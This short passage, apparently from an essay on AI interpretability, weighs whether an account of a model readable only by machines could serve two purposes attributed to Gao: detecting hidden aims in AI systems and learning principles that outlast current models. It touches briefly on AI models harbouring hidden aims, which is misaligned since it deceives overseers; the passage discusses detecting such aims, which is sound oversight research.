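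An account that only machines can read could help detect hidden aims, one of Gao's two purposes, if its answers are easy to check. It would help less with the other purpose, learning things that outlast today's models, unless the machines could also identify the general principles and explain them briefly enough for people to use in designing the next system.
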